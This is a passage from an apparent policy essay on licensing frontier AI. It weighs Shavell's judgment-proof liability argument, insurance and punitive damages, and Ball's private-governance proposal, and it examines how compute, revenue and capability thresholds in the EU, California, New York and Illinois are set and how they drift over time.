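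The remaining consideration is ability to pay. Someone who could not pay for the harm he might cause is judgment-proof. Shavell notes that this is common among firms as well as individuals. The threat of a lawsuit deters them too little, so they take less care than they should and are more willing to take up risky activities.

### A $50 billion disaster

Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion, and the firm that might cause it has $5 billion. The yearly chance of the disaster is 1 percent, but a precaution costing $100 million a year would cut it to 0.1 percent. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.9 percent of $50 billion, or $450 million a year, so society's net gain is $350 million a year. But the firm can lose no more than its $5 billion. The precaution saves it 0.9 percent of that, or $45 million a year, so a firm that cares only about money will not spend the $100 million.

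In Shavell's model, the social goal is to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm. The firm instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue, *y* is the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of *h* and *y*. The example assumes that victims always sue. If they had only a 50% chance of tracing the disaster to the firm, its saving would fall to $22.5 million.

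| The firm's assets | What the precaution saves the firm each year | Does the firm pay $100 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 million | No |
| $5 billion | $45 million | No |
| $11.1 billion | about $100 million | Break-even |
| $20 billion | $180 million | Yes |
| $50 billion or more | $450 million | Yes |

A firm with $20 billion takes this precaution even though it could not pay for the whole disaster, but it might skip a further precaution. If spending another $20 million would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, society's expected loss would fall by $25 million, but the firm's would fall by only $10 million, less than the precaution costs.

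In Shavell's basic model, the best regulatory standard is zero when firms can pay for all the harm they might do and victims always sue, because liability already makes every firm careful enough. This suggests requiring a license only where the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets plus its insurance. The limit is principled because it confines licensing to the cases that justify it, where the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.

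Between the extremes, Shavell usually recommends requiring firms both to meet a standard and to pay for the harm they cause. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the fear of lawsuits leads many firms to do more than it requires. Liability may therefore make a license's requirements less strict without replacing the license. Friedman's account of medicine suggests that licensing can also weaken liability. He says that licensing made malpractice suits harder to win, because a doctor who testified against a colleague risked losing the right to practice in approved hospitals.

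### Insurance and punitive damages

A defender of liability can reply that the state should require the firm to buy insurance. Cover for the full $50 billion would cost at least $500 million a year without the precaution and about $50 million with it, so taking the precaution would save the firm $450 million a year, exactly what it saves society. The firm would not buy this cover voluntarily, because its expected loss without insurance or precautions is only $50 million a year. Requiring $12 billion of cover would be enough to induce this one precaution, since taking it would cut the premium by $108 million a year, but most victims of a disaster would go unpaid.

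Liability insurance encourages precaution only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise the premium does not depend on the firm's precautions, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take them. The insurer would have to inspect the laboratory and judge the model, so it would need much of the knowledge that Hayek's followers say officials lack. Insurers could at least compete to judge well, but they may lack the money to pay for the largest disasters.

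An insurance requirement is not a license if the state accepts any solvent insurer's policy. But a developer that no insurer will cover cannot lawfully operate, so insurers' refusal has the same effect as an official's refusal to grant a license. The state could also expand the regime without changing who must insure, by raising the amount of cover it requires.

Punitive damages, which exceed the harm done, address the problem of harm that victims can't trace to a firm. If victims can trace only one attack in four, Shavell would have courts multiply damages by four, so that the firm pays for the full harm on average. A firm with $5 billion could pay $4 billion for a $1 billion attack, so the higher damages would deter it. Raising its bill for the $50 billion disaster to $200 billion would not deter it any further, because it would still lose only $5 billion.

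The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this: courts would impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that revealed a risk of catastrophe. Suppose the firm's carelessness also gives it a 10 percent yearly chance of a small accident, which the precaution would cut to 1 percent. If each small accident cost the firm $620 million, the precaution would save it about $56 million in expected payments. Added to the original $45 million, that just justifies spending $100 million on the precaution. Because the firm can afford the damages, the prospect of paying them can deter it. But the method fails if no smaller accident precedes the catastrophe, and it requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

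### Whom the stopping point would cover

If a start-up with $500 million and a technology company with $500 billion were each about to release the same model, which could cause $50 billion in harm, the proposed rule would require a license only from the start-up. Most proposals for frontier AI do the reverse, because their thresholds of capability or training compute cover the companies that can afford the largest models and exempt small developers.

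The two approaches conflict less than this example suggests, because small developers usually build less capable models. If the start-up's model could do at most $100 million of harm, the start-up could pay for it and would need no license. A disaster costing several trillion dollars would bankrupt even the large company, so it too would need a license for a model that could cause one. The rule differs most from the usual proposals for harms of intermediate size, which a large company could pay for and a small one could not.

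The rule covers far too many small actors. A delivery driver who killed a pedestrian could rarely pay for the death in full, and many small businesses could start a fire that destroyed the building next door. Shavell's concern with the cost of running a regime provides a lower limit. If every sum in the example were divided by a thousand, the disaster would cost $50 million and the precaution $100,000, and society's net gain from the precaution would fall from $350 million to $350,000. A license review costing $1 million would then be worthwhile for the original firm but wasteful for the small one, although the two are equally judgment-proof. This gives a principled reason to exempt small developers, but if reviews became cheaper, more of them would need a license.

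A firm can also change its assets, for example by putting the risky project in a subsidiary with little money. This is why Shavell's list of remedies includes making a party with some control over the judgment-proof firm liable too. Much of a developer's wealth may consist of its market value, which would collapse after a disaster, when victims needed compensation. Officials must also estimate the possible harm. If they raise their estimate from $4 billion to $6 billion, a firm with $5 billion now needs a license, even though its work has not changed. New evidence might justify the higher estimate, but officials might also choose it out of ordinary caution if they expect blame for a disaster and none for an unnecessary review.

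### Ball's exception

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, accepts the argument about ability to pay but does not conclude that AI needs a license. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter, he calls himself a conservative and, "in most ways that matter for policy, a libertarian". He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and pricing, pauses in development, and taxes to protect jobs. He also dislikes having judges and juries second-guess the design of algorithms, so he does not share Friedman's confidence in lawsuits.

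His one exception is state management of catastrophic risks, meaning extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants. He expects biological weapons to become a real problem soon. He does not include the possibility that an AI system might itself try to kill or enslave humanity. Nozick's principle suggests almost the opposite line. It would cover loss of control but probably not misuse, so a regime limited to what both men allow would regulate neither risk.

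Ball offers four reasons for the exception. Catastrophes are very bad, and defending the nation is a central purpose of the state. Developers also have too little incentive to prevent them. If a malicious user of an Anthropic model did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion could pay for at most 16% of it. Finally, he thinks the state will intervene whatever libertarians want. He fears that national security officials who understand what frontier AI can do will try to keep it from the public, and he would rather define a narrow role for the state before that happens.

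Friedman and Ball therefore disagree about what causes expansion. Friedman expects a mild rule to grow into a strict one, so he would oppose even the mild rule. Ball expects having no rule to lead to a much larger seizure of power, so he would adopt a limited rule early. Comparing cases in which governments adopted narrow rules early with similar cases in which they waited for a crisis would help to decide between these views, if such a comparison were possible.

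In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes an institutional limit, with private bodies standing between the state and AI developers. The government would authorize and oversee several competing bodies. A developer could choose to join one, and the body would check whether the developer met a heightened standard of care. The checks might cover the security of training data, resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and monitoring for illicit requests. In return, the developer would gain protection from liability when customers misused its models.

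Ball prefers this to a single agency partly because an agency would give every profession threatened by AI one place to lobby for restrictions. He also doubts an agency would get enough money or adopt new technology quickly enough. But he does not think punishing people who misuse AI is enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each case, while the developer would have little duty to prevent further frauds.

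The proposal is a form of certification, because a developer that declines to join can still release its model. It would leave self-driving cars and robots to existing law, and would mainly address physical harm and loss of property. Yet Ball thinks regulation should apply to whole firms, including their research practices and the models they use only internally. Legislators could add other harms, such as algorithmic bias, but he says they would then have to grant matching protection from civil rights suits. That condition could discourage expansion, though much of the burden of any expansion would fall on the people who lost the right to sue. The regime could also grow the way certification did in Friedman's example of accountancy, where many states reserved more and more tasks for certified accountants until certification was in effect a license for those tasks.

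The worked example also shows a weakness in the incentive to join. A firm with $5 billion that takes no precautions expects to pay $50 million a year for the disaster. If joining required the $100 million precaution, protection from liability would be worth only half what the precaution costs, and the firm would stay out. Joining would be worthwhile only for a firm with more than $10 billion, and at $11.1 billion the threat of a lawsuit would make a firm take the precaution anyway. Protection from smaller and more frequent lawsuits, whose damages the $5 billion firm could pay in full, might still persuade it to join.

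## How thresholds for frontier AI are set

Existing AI laws set thresholds using numbers that a developer can look up or calculate, chiefly the amount of computation used to train a model and the company's yearly revenue. A developer that exceeds these thresholds must disclose information, test its models or undergo an audit, but it does not need a license. The laws do not compare a developer's assets with an estimate of the harm it might do, as officials would have to if they required a license only where a developer could not pay for that harm. The thresholds still matter to the argument about licensing because anyone who drafted a frontier license would probably start from them.

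### From a danger to a number

Legislators who write a threshold have to name the danger, choose a proxy for it, pick a value, and decide what crossing that value proves. American legislators made these choices in the Clean Air Act, a pollution law that does require permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) explains that the act requires permits for chemical plants and certain other facilities that emit, or could emit, at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The threshold for all other facilities is 250 tons. The danger is dirty air and the proxy is tonnage. Crossing the threshold is conclusive, so a plant needs a permit even if the wind carries its smoke out to sea.

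Thresholds for frontier AI require a longer chain of proxies, in which training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and those capabilities are a proxy for the harm that might follow. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions with several layers of proxies easily drift from their original purpose.

Governments also disagree about the legal effect of exceeding a compute threshold. In California, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a frontier model, even if it turns out to be mediocre. The European Union only presumes that a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The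 European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

A law that combines two tests can cover models that meet either one or only those that meet both. California's SB 1047 took each approach at different stages. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version covered a model only if it was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The change would have made no difference at first, because any training run of that size then cost more than $100 million. But the earlier version would have covered future models that performed as well with less compute, while the final version would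 have stopped covering large models once they cost $100 million or less to train.

### Training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

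6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP,

which is above the European line and a little over a third of the way to California's.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token. Trained on the same data, it needs 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so it stays below the European threshold despite having five times as many parameters. A developer can check the result against its hardware use. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

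A developer knows these quantities before training starts, so a license for training could depend on them. An outsider who monitors data centers may also be able to verify them.

Compute is harder to count when a model is near the threshold. California and New York include the compute used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers. In mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* reported that these later stages took perhaps 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and that many observers expected the share to rise. If the main run takes 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and later stages make up a fifth of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model crosses the threshold only because of the later stages.

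Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count the computation that produces artificial training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to generate five trillion tokens. A developer that then uses 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for training exceeds California's threshold only if generating the data counts. They raise similar doubts about failed runs that a developer has to restart and about models that keep learning after release. A regulator could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to favor whichever method kept them under the threshold.

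A more serious problem is that a model below the threshold can be more capable than one above it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models perform better when they use more computation to work through a problem, but a training threshold does not count this computation because it happens after training. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, and obtain much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

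### Money

A money threshold can use a model's training cost, or the company's research spending or revenue. SB 1047 used training cost, calculated at market prices for rented computers. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, which is over the bill's $100 million threshold. If the rent falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million and the model falls below the threshold. The model is the same, so a cost test is reasonable only if the aim is to spare developers with modest budgets, or if cheap models are so common by then that one more adds little danger.

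California, New York and Illinois impose the heavier duties on AI developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Accountants can verify this easily, and counting affiliates stops a company from escaping the duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But revenue does not measure any property of the model itself. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing falls below the threshold. A laboratory whose annual sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion also stays below it until the following January.

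A few months before California adopted its revenue test, Bommasani and colleagues advised against using the usual measures of company size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with very influential models, and noted that even Anthropic and OpenAI might look small by measures such as headcount. They also worried that such tests would cover huge companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. California avoids this second problem because a company is covered only if it has also trained, or begun to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the revenue test can still miss small companies with influential models. Like most proposals for frontier AI, it also exempts the developers least able to pay for a disaster.

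### Tested capability

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, defined the models it covered in two ways. One definition was based on ability, such as whether a model could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon, or help users find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Ability is a much more direct measure of danger than compute is. But the definition also required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, so it excluded smaller models with the same abilities.

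The main weakness of a capability test is timing, as Belfield noted. It would be hard to impose a legal duty that has to begin before the results are available, such as protecting the model from theft during development. Experts also disagree about which tests show a dangerous ability and how well a laboratory test predicts what would happen outside the laboratory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if legal duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for one, and the public currently depends on them to look. A rule could reduce this problem by requiring tests of every model above some amount of compute and having outsiders run them. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and hardly any decided that it did.

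Drafters can also define capability relative to the best existing systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count an AI system as frontier if it is general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They acknowledge that this misses specialized systems, which can be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall. A relative definition adjusts automatically as the technology advances, but it doesn't measure danger. The best models would count as frontier even if every model were harmless, and a model that could help make a weapon would stop counting once it fell more than a year behind, even though it could still help make the weapon.

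### The size of the possible harm

A statute could instead refer directly to the harm. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of SB 53 in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident caused by a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. These figures determine which risks a covered developer has to write about, not which developers the law covers.

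Because the threshold counts only harm from a single incident, it excludes smaller harms that add up. If criminals used a model for 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Possible harm would also be hard to use as a test of who needs a license. An official would have to forecast a disaster that has never happened, and could not easily tell whether it would cause $900 million or $1.1 billion in harm.

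SB 53 contains something close to a principled limit. It excludes risks from information that anyone can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad kind of model the law covers. This resembles the test of added risk that Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Ruling out foundation models as sources also addresses a difficulty with that test, because developers could not cite a dangerous model that a thief had published to claim that their own added nothing. But the exclusion covers only information, so it is little help in judging a model that can carry out an attack itself.

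### The thresholds in law

The table leaves out exceptions and smaller duties.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as an indication | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, rebuttable | Notice to the Commission, testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, security |
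| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | A public report on each new model, incident reports |
| | and $500 million in revenue | Also a published safety framework that the developer must follow, and summaries of its risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Same as California | Similar to California's; large developers must also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of the state office |
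| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Similar to California's; large developers must also undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million in training cost | A safety plan and reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage |

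The lower European figure comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and can produce language, or images or video from text. The figure is meant to indicate how general a model is likely to be, not how dangerous it is.

The three states differ mostly in details. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes.

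New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the State Senate's text, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. This is registration, because the section does not require the developer to show that its model is safe. But the wording is close to that of a license, and a legislature could make it one with a small change, by requiring approval of the statement instead of only its filing.

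### Developers' own capability levels

Leading developers also set their own thresholds, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

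In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

This response was more targeted than one a compute threshold could have produced, because a test of cyber skills helps identify which of a model's abilities a developer should restrict, while training compute does not. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the definition, judged whether Astra met it, and chose the safeguards.

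State law gives such levels some force. California requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to follow its own framework. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to do so and $3 million for later ones. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore raise the bar for its own highest level without anyone's approval, even though these levels are the thresholds most closely tied to evidence of danger.

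### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using compute as an initial filter to identify models worth a closer look. They would rely on other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what precautions a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so she expects fixed thresholds to miss high-risk models.

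The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Heim and Koessler do not claim that compute measures danger, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone and may work best as a first filter. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would combine compute with tests of capability. They compare the arbitrary cut-off to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which remains useful even though driving at 66 is about as safe. They also observe that when two of the newer reasoning models get the same time to think, the one with more training compute still tends to do better.

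Using compute as an initial filter is a good answer to the charge that compute has become irrelevant, but it doesn't answer Hooker's objection about small models. A closer look can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody examines a dangerous one that it misses. The European power to designate smaller models is one remedy, though it gives officials discretion that a numerical threshold alone would not.

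How much it matters that a threshold catches harmless models depends on the duty it triggers. Suppose 20 models cross a threshold and two of them are dangerous. A reporting duty would make the developers of the other 18 file unnecessary reports, while a licensing requirement would keep those 18 models off the market until an official had reviewed them. The argument for using compute as a filter therefore supports a duty to notify and test much better than it supports a license. It could still support a license if the review were quick and officials had to approve any model that passed the tests.

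### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the trigger for regulation on the developer rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year or plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration and take no position on how strict the duties should be.

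Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that several dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or dozens of small models might together do what none could do alone. A company might also use a powerful model internally, where the risk depends on its staff and its other systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly and a single management failure can make a safe product dangerous, but it regulates medicines one at a time because a finished drug does not change.

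They also expect a spending threshold to need less revision than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. A spending threshold would also exempt small companies, which they think would protect competition and save scarce government expertise for the most advanced developers.

Arnold and Bernardo argue, against Ball and Ramakrishnan, that the special problems of foundation models arise from the models rather than from the companies that make them, which vary considerably. If a developer obtained a dangerous model cheaply, by copying a rival's methods or by distillation, both Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger and a compute threshold would miss it.

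A company-based rule also leaves more room for expansion. A threshold for models limits the law to certain products, at least on paper. Once a company is covered, a regulator can reach everything it does, from hiring to the handling of trade secrets, and can add duties without moving the threshold. A company license would resemble a bank charter, and withdrawing it would stop all of the company's frontier work, whereas refusing to license a model would block only one product.

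SB 53 already mixes the two approaches. It applies to developers based on a model's training compute, and imposes heavier duties on those whose revenue is also high enough. Those duties extend to a developer's security, its internal governance and its own use of its models.

### Danger or convenience

The choice of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was not based on evidence that models become dangerous at that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research finding that links that amount of compute to catastrophic risk, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for it. When the executive order adopted the figure in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and its rivals.

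The threshold's later spread to other states is not independent evidence for it. New York's original law also had a $100 million cost test and covered distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature replaced its definitions with California's. The amendment also replaced a test based on compute with the $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois closely followed both states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Three legislatures now use the same number because companies find a common rule easier to follow, which is a sensible reason but is unrelated to danger.

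The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> has a similar origin, one generation of models earlier. When the EU institutions agreed on the act in December 2023, the Commission explained that the threshold would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The executive order's lower threshold for biological models is more plausibly based on danger, because a small model trained on genetic sequences might help design a pathogen even if it is useless for anything else. That risk supports a lower threshold but doesn't justify the exact factor of a thousand.

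The financial threshold in SB 53 is explicitly meant to cover few firms. The law's opening findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law also requires a yearly review of whether its definitions still apply to models at the frontier and to well-resourced developers. A review of whether the covered models were dangerous could recommend removing all of them, but this one is meant to identify the leading models and developers, and some will always fit that description. Sparing small companies can be a principled aim if reviewing them would cost more than the harm it prevents, as Shavell's argument about administrative costs suggests, but that does not justify exempting a small company whose model could cause a catastrophe.

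California's legislature recognized this problem in another finding, which says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." If the legislature later extended the law to those companies because their models had become dangerous, it would be changing the limit it wrote into the law for the same reason it gave when it set that limit.

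## How coverage changes while the threshold stays fixed

A legislature has to pass another bill to change its threshold, but the law's coverage changes even if the legislature does nothing. Developers use more compute each year, so models well behind the frontier come to exceed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so a dangerous model may never reach the threshold.

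### Larger training runs

If the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, they become ten times larger in 1/log<sub>10</sub>(*g*) years. Fivefold growth gives 1/0.699, or 1.43 years, so the largest runs would go from the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to California's 10<sup>26</sup> in about 17 months. A developer that trains with a hundredth of the leader's compute, and grows at the same pace, crosses each threshold 34 months after the leader does.

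Growth this fast may not last. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models and hardware, reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest run grew fivefold a year while the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply would double every year. If the largest run also grew 2.5-fold a year, the 17 months would become 30, and coverage would still widen, but more slowly.

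In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* contained no model believed to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 became the first such model in February 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and estimated that two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10<sup>26</sup>, though it called the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. It also named 22 models that were probably, but not certainly, below 10<sup>25</sup>.

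These counts are rough because many developers do not publish how much compute they used. In those cases, Epoch estimates it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, for example, so an error of that size could move the model over California's threshold. The list stops in mid-2025, and for 2026 Epoch projects about ten models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

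Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the largest training run of each future year from investment in hardware, hardware performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest run much as they were between 2010 and 2024, draws a sample of that year's models, and counts those above each threshold. In the median scenario, compute grows by a factor of 4.6 each year.

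| Notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them stay near the frontier. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after AI falls short of expectations, but the count still grows sixfold in three years.

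Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use the same database and a similar method. They build scenarios for how new models will be distributed by training compute, then count the models above each threshold. Their 90 percent range for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>. They also forecast that each year will add more models than the year before. Their agreement with Epoch is weaker support than it looks, because both forecasts extend trends in the same dataset.

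Both may also be too low. Epoch's projection covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or the best of their time, and it does not count later versions separately if they are built on the same training run. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. By the 2030s, 10<sup>26</sup> may be as far behind the frontier as 10<sup>23</sup> was in May 2025.

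The number of covered companies will grow more slowly than the number of covered models, because one company can release many models. In California, New York and Illinois, the heavier duties apply only to companies that also have revenue above $500 million. But that figure is fixed too, and a company with revenue of $50 million that triples every year passes it in about 25 months.

Belfield argues that a compute threshold keeps the burden on industry low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That reasoning no longer applies to a fixed threshold once frontier training runs have moved past it. Two hundred extra reports might be a nuisance, but if the threshold triggered a license requirement, officials would have two hundred extra applications to review, and each model would have to wait for a decision.

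### The same abilities from less compute

Suppose that an ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to produce today, and that training becomes three times as efficient each year. The compute required falls below the European threshold after about 25 months, and after four years it is 10<sup>26</sup>/3<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the prices used earlier for SB 1047, the cost of the run drops from $139 million to $1.7 million over the four years, even if chips get no cheaper.

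*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives some support to the assumption of threefold improvement. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Its range was 5 to 14 months, so after four years the ability might take as little as 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or as much as 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for help with weapons falls at the same rate.

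European guidelines address one source of this drift. A smaller, more efficient version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). This rule concerns the lower tier of duties, and it does not cover a developer who reaches the same ability independently.

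Computation spent when someone uses a model weakens training thresholds further. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the European threshold may miss the source of new abilities unless officials stretch the phrase "computation used for its training" quite far. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier by using this kind of computation, which would make it harder for officials to track the models that matter.

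Adding this computation to the total would not solve the problem. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, so it would have to give 500 million such answers to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A threshold on that total would mostly measure how popular a model was, even though a single long answer could help an attacker.

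### The dilemma

A legislature that wants to correct for these trends has to decide what its threshold should track. Suppose it first sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because that is both the size of the largest training runs and the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. At the growth rates above, these two amounts soon differ.

| Year | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that follows the original danger | Ratio |
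|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 225 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3,375 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about 50,000 |

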